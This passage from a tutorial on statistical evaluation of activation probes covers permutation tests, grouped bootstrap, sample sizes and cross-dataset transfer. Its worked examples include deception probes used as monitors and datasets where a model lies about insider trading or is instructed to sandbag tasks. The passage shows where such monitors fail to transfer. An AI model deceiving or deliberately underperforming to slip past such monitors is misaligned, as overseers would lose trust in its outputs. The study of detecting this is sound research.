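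A test at the 5% level should give a false positive 5% of the time. The rates depended on the standard deviation they assumed for the average AUC:

| Assumed standard deviation | False positives |
|---|---|
| σ₀/√5, treating the seeds as independent | 22–32% |
| σ₀ | 7–11% |
| 1.4 σ₀ | 2–4% |

Dividing by √5 is wrong here because it assumes five separate datasets, and the five seeds only split the same dataset in different ways. The actual standard deviation was 1.17 to 1.31 times σ₀, so σ₀ was too small even without the division. Hai and Li chose a factor of 1.4 to leave a margin above the largest ratio, which makes their test slightly conservative.

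These figures exclude one setting, which included duplicate sentences because the pool had too few distinct ones. In that setting, the actual standard deviation was 1.92 times σ₀, and even the widened test had a false-positive rate of 12%.

With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, σ₀ = √(101 / 30,000) ≈ 0.058. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires an AUC above 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.058 = 0.595. Multiplying σ₀ by the calibration factor of 1.4 raises the cut-off to 0.634, so a probe with an AUC of 0.61 would pass the plain test but fail the calibrated one.

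The factor of 1.4 comes from Hai and Li's protocol, in which the label did not depend on the group. Informative sentences came in pairs with opposite labels, and the rest had random labels. In the invented dataset, all four wordings of a scenario have the same label. If they also get nearly the same score, the data behave like 30 deceptive and 30 honest examples, and the plain cut-off is 0.624. Using 120 examples of each in the formula would give 0.561, which is far too easy to pass. Multiplying the 0.624 cut-off's margin above 0.5 by 1.4 would raise the cut-off to 0.673, but the right factor for these data is unknown, so it's safer to simulate the null distribution or use the permutation test below.

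Running many tests also makes false positives more likely. In Hai and Li's simulations, a family of 24 tests that used plain σ₀ had an 83% to 95% chance of at least one false positive. With the widened test and a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, the chance fell to 3% or less in the settings with 1,000 runs.

### The permutation test, step by step

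A permutation test needs no formula for the null distribution, because it creates one by shuffling the labels of the actual data. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2021), in *Better-than-chance classification for signal detection*, describe the general procedure. On the invented dataset it becomes:

1. Run the complete evaluation on the real labels and record the score.
2. Shuffle the 60 labels among the scenarios, giving all four wordings of a scenario the same new label.
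3. Run the complete evaluation again with the shuffled labels, including the division into folds, any choice of settings and the training of every probe.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times or more.
5. Count the shuffles that scored at least as high as the real labels. With B shuffles, the p-value is (1 + count) / (1 + B).

The added 1 treats the real labelling as one of the possible shuffles, so the p-value can never be zero. In code, with *scenario* holding a number from 0 to 59 for each prompt:

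```python
real = evaluate(acts, labels[scenario], scenario)
null = [evaluate(acts, rng.permutation(labels)[scenario], scenario)
        for _ in range(999)]
p_value = (1 + sum(s >= real for s in null)) / (1 + len(null))
```

Shuffling the labels of the 240 rows separately would break the link between wordings of the same scenario and make the null distribution too narrow. Suppose the probe scores 58% with the real labels and treats the four wordings of a scenario alike. Shuffling rows would give accuracies with a standard deviation of about 3.2 points and a p-value of about 0.007, so 58% would look significant. Shuffling whole scenarios would give a standard deviation of about 6.5 points and a p-value of about 0.11. If every group instead contains one example of each class, as with a statement and its negation, the right shuffle swaps the two labels in each pair with probability one half.

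The folds also have to be balanced after each shuffle. If the researcher reuses folds that were balanced for the real labels, some will be unbalanced for the shuffled ones. This pushes the shuffled scores below chance and makes the real score look better than it is. The researcher can avoid this by creating new balanced folds for every shuffle or by shuffling labels only among scenarios in the same fold.

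Very small datasets limit how low the test's p-value can go. With three deceptive and three honest scenarios, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value can't go below 0.05.

### Retraining the probe on every shuffle

Shuffling the labels against saved scores, as Miglani and colleagues did, leaves out the variation from training. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, encountered a related problem when testing whether a language model's training data included a benchmark's questions. Braun trained probes to distinguish the suspect questions from similar ones the model could not have seen, and tried two tests on simulated data with no contamination.

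In Braun's simulations, a bootstrap that resampled the questions but kept the probes fixed gave false positives 3.0% to 8.7% of the time at a nominal 5% level. A permutation test that retrained the probes gave them 2.0% to 2.5% of the time. This comparison is only a rough measure of the effect of retraining, because the tests also differ in other ways and Braun ran only 40 to 60 simulations per setting.

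The null distribution in a permutation test needs to include the variation in everything estimated from the data. In Braun's tests on real models, the statistic subtracts a baseline, estimated by training probes to separate two halves of the uncontaminated questions. The permutation test treated this baseline as exact, but when Braun re-estimated it with other random splits, it varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the null distribution. The one significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 once the test included the baseline's uncertainty.

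In a study of 100 prompts, Jalal-Kamali shuffled the labels 200 times for each layer and repeated the five-fold cross-validation each time, including the inner search for a penalty. From layer 16 onward, the score with the real labels was higher than all 200 shuffled scores, which gives p = 1/201, or about 0.005, the lowest value that 200 shuffles can produce. A Bonferroni correction for the 20 layers tested requires 0.0025, so a study with many layers needs more shuffles or a null distribution of the best score across layers. The peak balanced accuracy of 0.866 is still clearly above chance, by about seven standard deviations under the binomial formula.

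Retraining can be expensive. The nested search described earlier took 5,125 fits, so 200 shuffles would take about a million, or 28 hours at a tenth of a second each. Braun avoids most of this cost by using ridge regression, which predicts labels of +1 and −1 by least squares with an L2 penalty. Its out-of-fold scores are a matrix times the list of labels:

scores = Π y

The matrix Π depends only on the activations, the folds and the penalty, so a researcher can compute it once and then retrain on any shuffled labels with one multiplication. A thousand shuffles take seconds. The folds and the penalty have to stay fixed, so the researcher should shuffle the labels within folds. This method doesn't work for logistic regression, because its scores are not a linear function of the labels.

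### What a permutation test can miss

A significant result means that the activations and labels are related, but it doesn't identify the relationship. In Jalal-Kamali's data, a probe would get a significant score whether it detected the ambiguity of a prompt or a decision the model had already made about its reply.

A non-significant result is weak evidence that there is no signal. Rosenblatt and colleagues compared tests based on a classifier's accuracy with tests that compare the two classes directly, for example by the distance between their averages. In simulations with 40 examples and 23 features, the direct tests detected a moderate difference more often than the accuracy tests. In brain recordings of people listening to voices and other sounds, a direct test found 1,232 regions that responded differently to the two. An accuracy test found 441, including 399 of the same regions.

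Rosenblatt and colleagues suggest several reasons why a test based on accuracy can miss a difference between classes. Accuracy only counts right and wrong answers, so it ignores how far apart the scores are, and cross-validation trains each classifier on only part of the data. The regularization penalty that gives the best predictions may also be too weak for detecting a difference. They still consider accuracy suitable for measuring how well a particular classifier works, such as a monitor. But someone who wants to know whether a layer contains any information about deception could instead run a permutation test on the distance between class averages, which doesn't require training a probe.

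### The bootstrap over groups

The bootstrap gives an interval for almost any metric, including AUC and recall at a fixed threshold. For the invented dataset, we draw 60 scenarios at random with replacement each time, take all four prompts from each scenario, and recompute the metric from their saved out-of-fold scores. A scenario drawn twice counts twice. After 2,000 repetitions, the interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results. Drawing 30 deceptive and 30 honest scenarios in each repetition keeps the classes balanced.

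Kirin tested how much a language model's activations improve predictions of whether its answers to logic puzzles will be correct, over simple features such as answer length. It computed intervals by resampling questions instead of answers. With 170 questions, the AUC rose by 0.141, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.290. With 510 new questions, it rose by 0.095, with an interval from 0.038 to 0.157. The first interval is so wide because the held-out data contained only about 19 incorrect answers. The number of examples in the rarer class often limits precision more than the total number does.

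Resampling whole groups instead of single examples makes little difference to the interval when the groups are tiny. Yen had 67 positive examples from 63 people's biographies. The interval for one AUC was 0.866 to 0.939 when resampling people and 0.863 to 0.940 when resampling single claims.

This bootstrap keeps the probes fixed, so it reflects variation from the choice of test scenarios but mostly leaves out variation from the choice of training scenarios. Yousef (2019), in *Assessment of multiple-biomarker classifiers*, argues that error bars should include both. He notes that developers who say their classifier is finished usually go on collecting data and retraining, and the new version's accuracy can then fall well outside an interval based on test examples alone.

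Retraining the probe on each bootstrap sample can put copies of the same scenario on both sides of a split, so all copies have to stay in the same fold. Even then, each training set has fewer distinct scenarios than the original. The method of Bates and colleagues avoids duplicates. A cruder option is to widen the interval by a factor of perhaps 1.2 to 1.6, judging by the simulations of Hai and Li and of Bates and colleagues.

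### Comparing the probe with random directions

Shuffling labels can't determine whether a probe's direction is special, as Yen's test of the NQ-Swap probe on claims from biographies shows. Each biography contained an altered year, and the model had restored the true year in 108 claims and copied the altered one in 62. At layer 28, the probe separated the two kinds of claim with an AUC of 0.98.

Yen shuffled the labels of these claims 2,000 times and recorded the best AUC across layers each time. The best AUC with the real labels was higher than all 2,000, so the labels are almost certainly related to the activations. Yen then kept the real labels and replaced the probe with random directions in activation space. At layer 28, 95% of these directions had AUCs between 0.09 and 0.91.

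If the labels were unrelated to the activations, 95% of the AUCs would fall between about 0.41 and 0.59, according to the formula for σ₀. The observed range is much wider, which means that the two kinds of claim differ along many directions. Yen suggests that a few directions with very high variance may be responsible, but does not test this.

Shuffling the labels tests whether the classes differ at all, because it removes any real difference between them. Comparing the trained probe with random directions keeps the labels intact and tests whether the probe separates the classes better than an arbitrary direction would. The distinction matters when a researcher trains a probe on one task and takes its success on another as evidence of a shared mechanism.

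At layer 25, for instance, Yen's probe had an AUC of 0.84, but this was within the range of AUCs for the random directions. After correction for testing 21 layers, the probe beat the random directions only at layer 28, with an adjusted p-value of 0.02. When Yen instead drew random directions that favoured those along which the claims' activations vary most, the adjusted p-value at layer 28 was 0.15. A probe trained directly on the claims had an AUC of at least 0.98 at every layer, so the claims were easy to separate and a high AUC was weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

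### Comparing two probes on the same folds

Two probes tested on the same examples tend to make some of the same mistakes, which cancel out in the difference between their scores. Suppose probe A gets 80 of 100 independent examples right and probe B gets 75. If the two results are treated as unrelated, the 5-point difference has a standard error of 5.9 points. But if seven examples are answered correctly only by A and two only by B, the correct standard error is 3.0 points. The 95% interval then runs from about −1 to 11 points, which is half as wide as the interval for unrelated results but still includes zero.

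For grouped data, the paired bootstrap serves the same purpose. Each repetition draws one set of scenarios, scores both probes on it and records the difference between their scores. Kirin reused the same resamples this way for every paired comparison. Checking whether the two probes' separate intervals overlap is a poor substitute, because the intervals can overlap even when one probe is consistently better.

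The corrected resampled t-test, from Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio, is meant for comparing training recipes over repeated splits. Let d̄ be the average difference in accuracy over J splits and s its standard deviation across them. The test statistic is

t = d̄ / (s √(1/J + n_test/n_train))

An ordinary t-test uses only 1/J. The extra term, the ratio of test to training examples, allows for the overlap between training sets. With 20 repetitions of five-fold cross-validation, J is 100 and the ratio is 1/4. If the average difference is 2 points and s is 6 points, the ordinary test gives t = 3.3, which looks highly significant, but the corrected test gives t = 0.65.

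The correction assumes that the differences from any two splits have a correlation equal to the share of data held out, here 0.2. Bates and colleagues object that estimates of this kind don't measure the covariance that causes the problem. The correction is therefore rough, but it is far better than treating 100 overlapping splits as independent.

### How many scenarios to label

The design effect helps in deciding what to collect. The table shows the 95% margin at an accuracy of 80%, with ρ = 0.5:

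| Scenarios | Wordings each | Prompts | Effective sample size | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 60 | ±10.1 points |
| 60 | 4 | 240 | 96 | ±8.0 points |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 109 | ±7.5 points |
| 120 | 2 | 240 | 160 | ±6.2 points |
| 240 | 1 | 240 | 240 | ±5.1 points |

Adding wordings to 60 scenarios can't raise the effective sample size above 60/ρ, which is 120 when ρ is 0.5. Spreading the same 240 prompts over more scenarios raises it much more, but may cost more. If each scenario costs C to write and label, and each wording costs an additional c, the most precise design for a given budget has about √((C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ) wordings per scenario. With C = 4c and ρ = 0.5, that is two wordings.

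A margin of error of ±w requires an effective sample size of 1.96² × p(1 − p)/w². For a margin of 5 points at 80% accuracy, this is 246, or 154 scenarios with four wordings each. If allowing for training widens the margin by a factor of 1.4, keeping it at 5 points would take nearly twice as many scenarios, about 300.

Detecting a weak signal takes more data than many probe studies have. According to Hai and Li's theory, a test with 50 examples of each class and their widened null distribution has an 80% chance of detecting a true AUC of about 0.70. Detecting an AUC of 0.60 with the same probability would take about 400 independent examples. If a smaller study finds nothing at that level, Hai and Li recommend calling it underpowered instead of concluding that the model is unbiased.

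If two similar probes disagree on 15% of examples and one is truly 5 points more accurate, a test needs about 460 independent examples to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

These calculations depend on ρ and on how often the probes disagree, which are rarely known in advance. Yousef recommends running a pilot study on new cases and using its total uncertainty, from both training and testing, to set the size of the main study. The 60 scenarios could serve as the pilot, but they will give only a rough estimate of ρ, so it is sensible to plan for a somewhat higher value.

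## Testing on a kind of data left out entirely

The error bars in the previous section apply to new scenarios from the same source. Suppose one person wrote all 60 scenarios of the invented dataset in one style and labelled the answers by one method. Grouped folds keep all the answers to a scenario in the same fold, but the training and test sets still share the author, style and labelling method. A probe can therefore do well in every fold by using a cue that exists only in this dataset.

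One such cue is the instruction to lie. Kumar used a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, to make Google's Gemma 3 models answer factual questions honestly or falsely. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model gave the correct answer anyway. For the model with 4 billion parameters, the probe's AUC was 0.999 on those examples and 0.998 on the real lies. Kumar notes that the probe might be detecting an intention to deceive or just the system prompt. Adding folds wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because every fold contains the same two kinds of prompt.

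The remedy is to leave out more than single scenarios. If the invented scenarios covered six topics, with ten scenarios each, the possible tests would be, from mildest to strictest:

| Left out of training | What a drop suggests | Independent results |
|---|---|---|
| A scenario | The probe relied on recognising scenarios | 60 |
| A topic | The probe relied on cues that differ between topics | 6 |
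| A whole dataset | The probe relied on the source, style or labelling method | One per dataset, often 1 to 6 |
| Natural data from deployment | The training data don't represent real use | One per deployment |

Each drop is relative to the test in the row above. The last row counts deployments because a labelled sample from one company's users, however large, gives only one result on how well the probe transfers to real use in general. If the claim is only about that company, the number of independent users or conversations matters instead.

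### Leaving out a topic, scenario type or error type

Leaving out a topic needs no new data. With the topic as the group identifier, scikit-learn's *LeaveOneGroupOut* uses each topic as the test set once. All the wordings of a scenario stay together as long as each scenario belongs to only one topic.

The results for single topics are very uncertain. If a topic has ten scenarios, the true accuracy is 75%, and the probe treats all wordings of a scenario alike, the standard error is about 14 points. The difference between a score of 60% on one topic and 90% on another could therefore easily be due to chance.

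The average over categories is uncertain partly because accuracy differs from one category to another. If eight categories have accuracies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% margin for their average is about 2.36 × 10/√8, or 8 points. The factor is 2.36 instead of 1.96 because eight results give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. More examples per category reduce the noise in each result, but not the real differences between categories. The margin assumes that the categories resemble a random sample of those the probe will be used on. It also assumes that the results are independent, although any two of the eight training sets share six categories.

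Yu and colleagues used this design to test whether probes can detect factors that affect blame. Their constructed stories cover eight scenario types, including traffic accidents, food allergies and military strikes. For each fold, they leave out one type and train on the other seven. Company scenarios appear in three versions with different relations between the characters, and they keep all three in the same fold.

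In each language, the number of scenarios per type ranges from 16 (family) to 120 (company). The average over folds is unweighted, so each type counts equally. This is the right average for a claim about a new type of scenario, but it gives the noisiest result as much influence as the most precise one.

Probes for two of the factors, intention and obligation, reached a balanced accuracy of nearly 90% in the larger models. These figures also include predictions from ten random folds of real Reddit stories, so they do not measure accuracy on unseen scenario types alone. In the constructed stories, a character's role determines whether the character had an obligation to prevent the harm. All eight scenario types could share this cue, so a probe might do well on a new type by detecting who is the parent or supervisor. Training on the constructed stories and testing on the Reddit ones would be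 a stricter test, and the data for it already exist.

Goel and colleagues left out one type of planted arithmetic error at a time. Their five types were adding 1 to the right answer, using the wrong operator, using the wrong unit, multiplying the answer by ten, and confusing a percentage with its complement, such as 30% with 70%. The table gives the AUC on the type left out:

| Type left out | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
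|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off by one | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Wrong operator | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong unit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ten times too large | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong percentage | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The standard and thinking versions of Qwen3-4B had identical scores, so the table lists them once. Off-by-one errors were the hardest for three of the four models, which makes sense because they change the text least. The grouped AUCs for these models were between 0.992 and 0.998, so leaving out an error type lowered the AUC by at most about 0.08. This is good evidence that the probes don't need a separate cue for each type of error.

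The result is weaker evidence that the probes detect errors in general. Goel and colleagues pooled the clean solutions across the five runs instead of leaving some out with each error type. If a probe was tested on clean solutions from its own training set, its AUC is too high. The error types may also share a superficial cue. A probe on the average of all the token vectors had an AUC of about 0.91 at layer 0, where the model has not yet combined any information across tokens. Many of the errors can therefore be detected from the mix of tokens alone, perhaps because wrong answers often contain unusual numbers. Leaving out one error type wouldn't remove such a cue from the others.

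More varied training data can often repair a drop in performance on a new category. Kumar had the models answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and a poet. Probes trained on plain answers did much worse on these, and for the largest model they did no better than chance. Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The average AUC on the unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters. The activations already contained a usable signal, but a probe could fit the original training data just as well with cues that depend on style. The signal could still be the system prompt, which provided the same kind of cue in all eight styles.

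### When a second dataset shares the cue

A new dataset is a stricter test only if it removes the cue the probe might be using. Zolfaghari trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, to distinguish a copy of a model fine-tuned on correct answers from one fine-tuned on wrong ones. The second dataset was seven subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The third test used 106 held-out TruthfulQA questions, reworded by replacing words, changing the sentence structure, or translating them into another language and back.

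| Model | TruthfulQA, in folds | MMLU | Reworded TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.58–0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.52–0.53 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-2-2B, three seeds | 1.000 | 0.994–0.999 | 0.55–0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.000 | 0.913 | 0.54–0.56 |

For four of the five models, the AUC hardly changed on exam questions about other subjects but fell almost to chance on reworded versions of the original kind of question. With 106 questions, the standard error of an AUC at chance is about 0.04, even if every question supplies one activation from each copy. Most of the scores in the last column are therefore not clearly above 0.5.

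Zolfaghari concludes that the probes depend on the surface phrasing of the questions, but a probe that depended on the phrasing of TruthfulQA should also have failed on MMLU, where every question is different. A probe could instead succeed on both datasets by detecting which copy of the model produced the activations. The activations for both datasets came from the same pair of copies, and Zolfaghari's control had shown that fine-tuning leaves a strong trace even when the training data have nothing to do with honesty.

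The rewording test may have used a pair of copies with different fine-tuning settings, in which case the trace may have changed along with the questions. Running the 106 questions in their original wording through the same copies would show whether the rewording or the change of copies caused the drop. An AUC still close to 1.0 would mean the rewording caused it, while an AUC near 0.5 would mean the copies did.

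The near-perfect MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that the probe detects dishonesty, even though MMLU is a separate dataset. A stronger test would be to fine-tune a new pair of copies on different questions and apply the old probe to them without retraining the probe. Each new pair would count as one independent result, no matter how many questions it answered.

### Deception probes on three other datasets

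Yoo and Skapars compared transfer with cross-validation on each target dataset. They trained a probe on 231 responses from role-playing scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B had a chance to lie, 172 of them deceptive. In two of the target datasets, the model plays a trader who has used inside information and either reports on the trade or is asked to confirm that it used none. In the third, called sandbagging, the model is instructed to do badly on some tasks.

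| Target dataset | Honest / deceptive | Trained on role-play | Cross-validated on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 194 / 61 | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, confirmation | 38 / 84 | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 375 / 246 | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The last column gives the scores of target-trained probes that Yoo and Skapars restricted to the 100 directions along which the role-play activations vary most. These probes still separated honest from deceptive responses well, so the low transfer scores were not due to missing information in those directions. The role-play probe had learned a combination of the directions that suited role-play. The cross-validated scores may be somewhat higher than these probes would achieve in new situations, though, since all the responses in an insider-trading dataset concern much the same situation.

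Three datasets are also very few for a general claim about transfer. The three transfer AUCs average 0.73, with a standard deviation of 0.14. If the datasets were a random sample from all deception datasets, the 95% interval for the average would run from about 0.39 to beyond 1. The results show that this probe transfers badly to some kinds of deception, but they give almost no information about the average AUC over other kinds.

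### From synthetic conversations to real ones

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic data and tested them on mostly natural data. The training set was about 8,000 conversations written by GPT-4o, half of them about high-stakes situations. The six test datasets, five of them natural, included medical notes, conversations between doctors and patients, and posts about mental health. The probes' mean AUC across all six was above 0.91.

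To remove dataset-specific cues beforehand, they had varied the language, length, tone and style of the synthetic conversations, and used a classifier based on word counts to find and remove examples whose labels were obvious from words such as "minor" or "trivial". As a check, they trained the probe on one variety, such as one language or tone, and tested it on the others. This had no significant effect on accuracy.

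Although the probes passed this test, they did worse on one real dataset, the mental health posts, than almost all the language-model classifiers they were compared with, and McKenzie and colleagues don't know why. On another dataset kept entirely for testing, a collection of attempts to provoke harmful replies, the probes beat every classifier except the largest. An average over six datasets hides such differences, so each dataset's score is worth reporting.

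The team also added examples from the target datasets to the training data. As few as 32 examples improved the probes. Even with 256, probes trained first on the synthetic data did better than probes trained only on target examples. For someone building a monitor, labelling a few dozen real inputs may help more than writing thousands of additional synthetic ones. But the improved score no longer measures transfer to an unfamiliar dataset, because the probe has trained on examples from the same source as the test.

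Even in these tests, GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so a probe could score well by learning what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes, even where those labels are wrong. Human annotators largely agreed with its labels, which reduces this concern. The team also discarded ambiguous examples and balanced the classes, so the test sets are easier than a real stream of conversations and have a different class ratio.

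### How much fold accuracy matters for a monitor

Someone who wants to deploy a monitor could reasonably ignore fold accuracy. For each of four model sizes, Kumar trained one probe on each of three deception datasets. All 12 probes had an AUC of at least 0.98 on test examples from their own dataset, but their AUCs on the other datasets ranged from 0.15 to 0.87. The scores on their own datasets did not indicate which probes would transfer. Relying on fold accuracy can also lead to choosing the wrong design, as Kramár and colleagues found with attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. A standard version raised too many false alarms on long prompts, and folds of short prompts could not have revealed this problem.

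A transfer score is hard to interpret without a cross-validated one. An AUC of 0.606 on sandbagging could mean that the activations contain little information about it, that the labels are unreliable, or that the probe learned the wrong cue. Cross-validation on the sandbagging data gave 0.869, which makes the first two unlikely and suggests that different training data would help. If it had also given about 0.6, collecting more role-play scenarios would probably not have helped, and checking the labels or trying another layer would have made more sense.

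Goel and colleagues' study has a gap of this kind. They trained a probe to detect planted errors and found that it was close to chance, with AUCs of 0.47 to 0.53, at predicting whether an error would make the model's final answer wrong. This probe is therefore a poor warning of failure, but the activations may still contain information that predicts it. Testing that requires training a new probe on whether the final answer was wrong and cross-validating it.

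When deciding whether to deploy a probe, the transfer score should take priority, and a high fold score shouldn't make up for a low transfer score. The fold score is still more useful for deciding what to fix. A low fold score on the training dataset suggests a weak probe or too few examples, and there is little reason to test the probe on other data until that is fixed. If cross-validated scores are high within both the training and target datasets but the transfer score is low, this suggests a difference between the datasets.

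### A table of training set by test set

With several datasets, the clearest layout has one row for each training set and one column for each test set. These are Kumar's AUCs for the largest model, where "role-play" means conversations in which the model plays a deceptive character, and "belief" means answers that contradict what the model appears to believe:

| Trained on | Factual questions | Role-play | Belief |
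|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Belief | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows the scores on unseen examples from the dataset the probe was trained on. With small datasets, these scores should come from grouped cross-validation. If a column is low everywhere, including the diagonal, the test dataset is hard or badly labelled. If only the diagonal entry is high, as for role-play here, probes trained on that dataset can distinguish its classes, but probes trained on the other datasets can't.

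The scores in the table depend on the direction of transfer. A probe trained on role-play separates honest and deceptive answers to factual questions fairly well, but a probe trained on factual questions fails on role-play. A transfer score in one direction is therefore not enough to conclude that two datasets share a signal.

Reversing the sign of the probe that scored 0.15 would not be a reliable fix, because the score on the same pair of datasets was 0.22 for the two smallest models and 0.75 for the 12-billion-parameter model.

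Differences between rows should reflect the kind of training data, not its amount or the choice of layer. Training on the same number of independent groups from each dataset, with the same class ratio, helps ensure this. Kumar used the best layer for each training dataset, then checked whether a layer suited to the test dataset would work better. Switching to that layer lowered the AUC slightly on average, by 0.048 and 0.028 in the two largest models, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the failures.

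This code fills in the table for one layer and penalty fixed in advance:

```python
for a in names:
    probe = make_probe().fit(acts[a], y[a])
    for b in names:
        if a == b:
            table[a, b] = cross_val_score(make_probe(), acts[a], y[a],
                groups=groups[a], cv=cv, scoring="roc_auc").mean()
        else:
            table[a, b] = roc_auc_score(y[b], probe.decision_function(acts[b]))
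```

Another useful row shows the results when each column's probe is trained on all the other datasets together. This is called leave-one-dataset-out, and it is closer to what someone building a probe would do with several datasets available. Each training dataset should have the same class ratio. Otherwise the probe can learn that text in the style of one dataset is usually deceptive, which doesn't help on a new dataset and may reduce accuracy.

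### Why the final test needs a dataset of its own

Choosing which probe to deploy by taking the best transfer score in the table uses the test datasets for selection, which inflates that score just as choosing a layer on the test fold does. On a target with 50 honest and 50 deceptive examples, the best of 32 unrelated probes with no real signal would have an expected AUC of about 0.62, which could be mistaken for weak transfer.

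To measure how much target labels can help, Yoo and Skapars searched for a small set of directions from the role-play data that gave the best AUC on the target, then trained the probe only on role-play. This raised the AUC from 0.706 to 0.929 on insider-trading reports and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. They scored the probe on target examples that the search had not used, but they call the result an upper bound rather than an estimate of transfer because the search needs target labels. When a language model instead picked the directions using only descriptions of the role-play data, the AUCs were 0.881 and 0.662, and only these figures are relevant to someone who has no target labels.

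With three datasets, one can train on the first, choose the layer, penalty and threshold on the second, and score the third once. McKenzie and colleagues did something similar, choosing the layer by cross-validation on the synthetic data and the type of probe on development examples from four of the outside datasets. They didn't use the other two outside datasets to make either choice. The type they chose was not quite the best on the test data, which is normal when the test data aren't used to choose.

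Kramár and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of data, validated them on separate examples of two of those kinds, and tested them on all five plus four kinds used only for testing, including long prompts with and without attacks. The probes' failure on long prompts led the team to design new types of probe. If the team used the same long prompts to test the new designs, the new probes' scores are probably somewhat too high, because results on those prompts had already influenced the design.

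If there are at least three datasets but none can be set aside permanently, each can serve in turn as the final test set. The researcher chooses the probe's settings by leave-one-dataset-out cross-validation on the other datasets, trains the probe on all of them, and tests it on the final test set. This is nested cross-validation with datasets in place of folds. Four datasets give four results, and the spread between them is usually more informative than their average.
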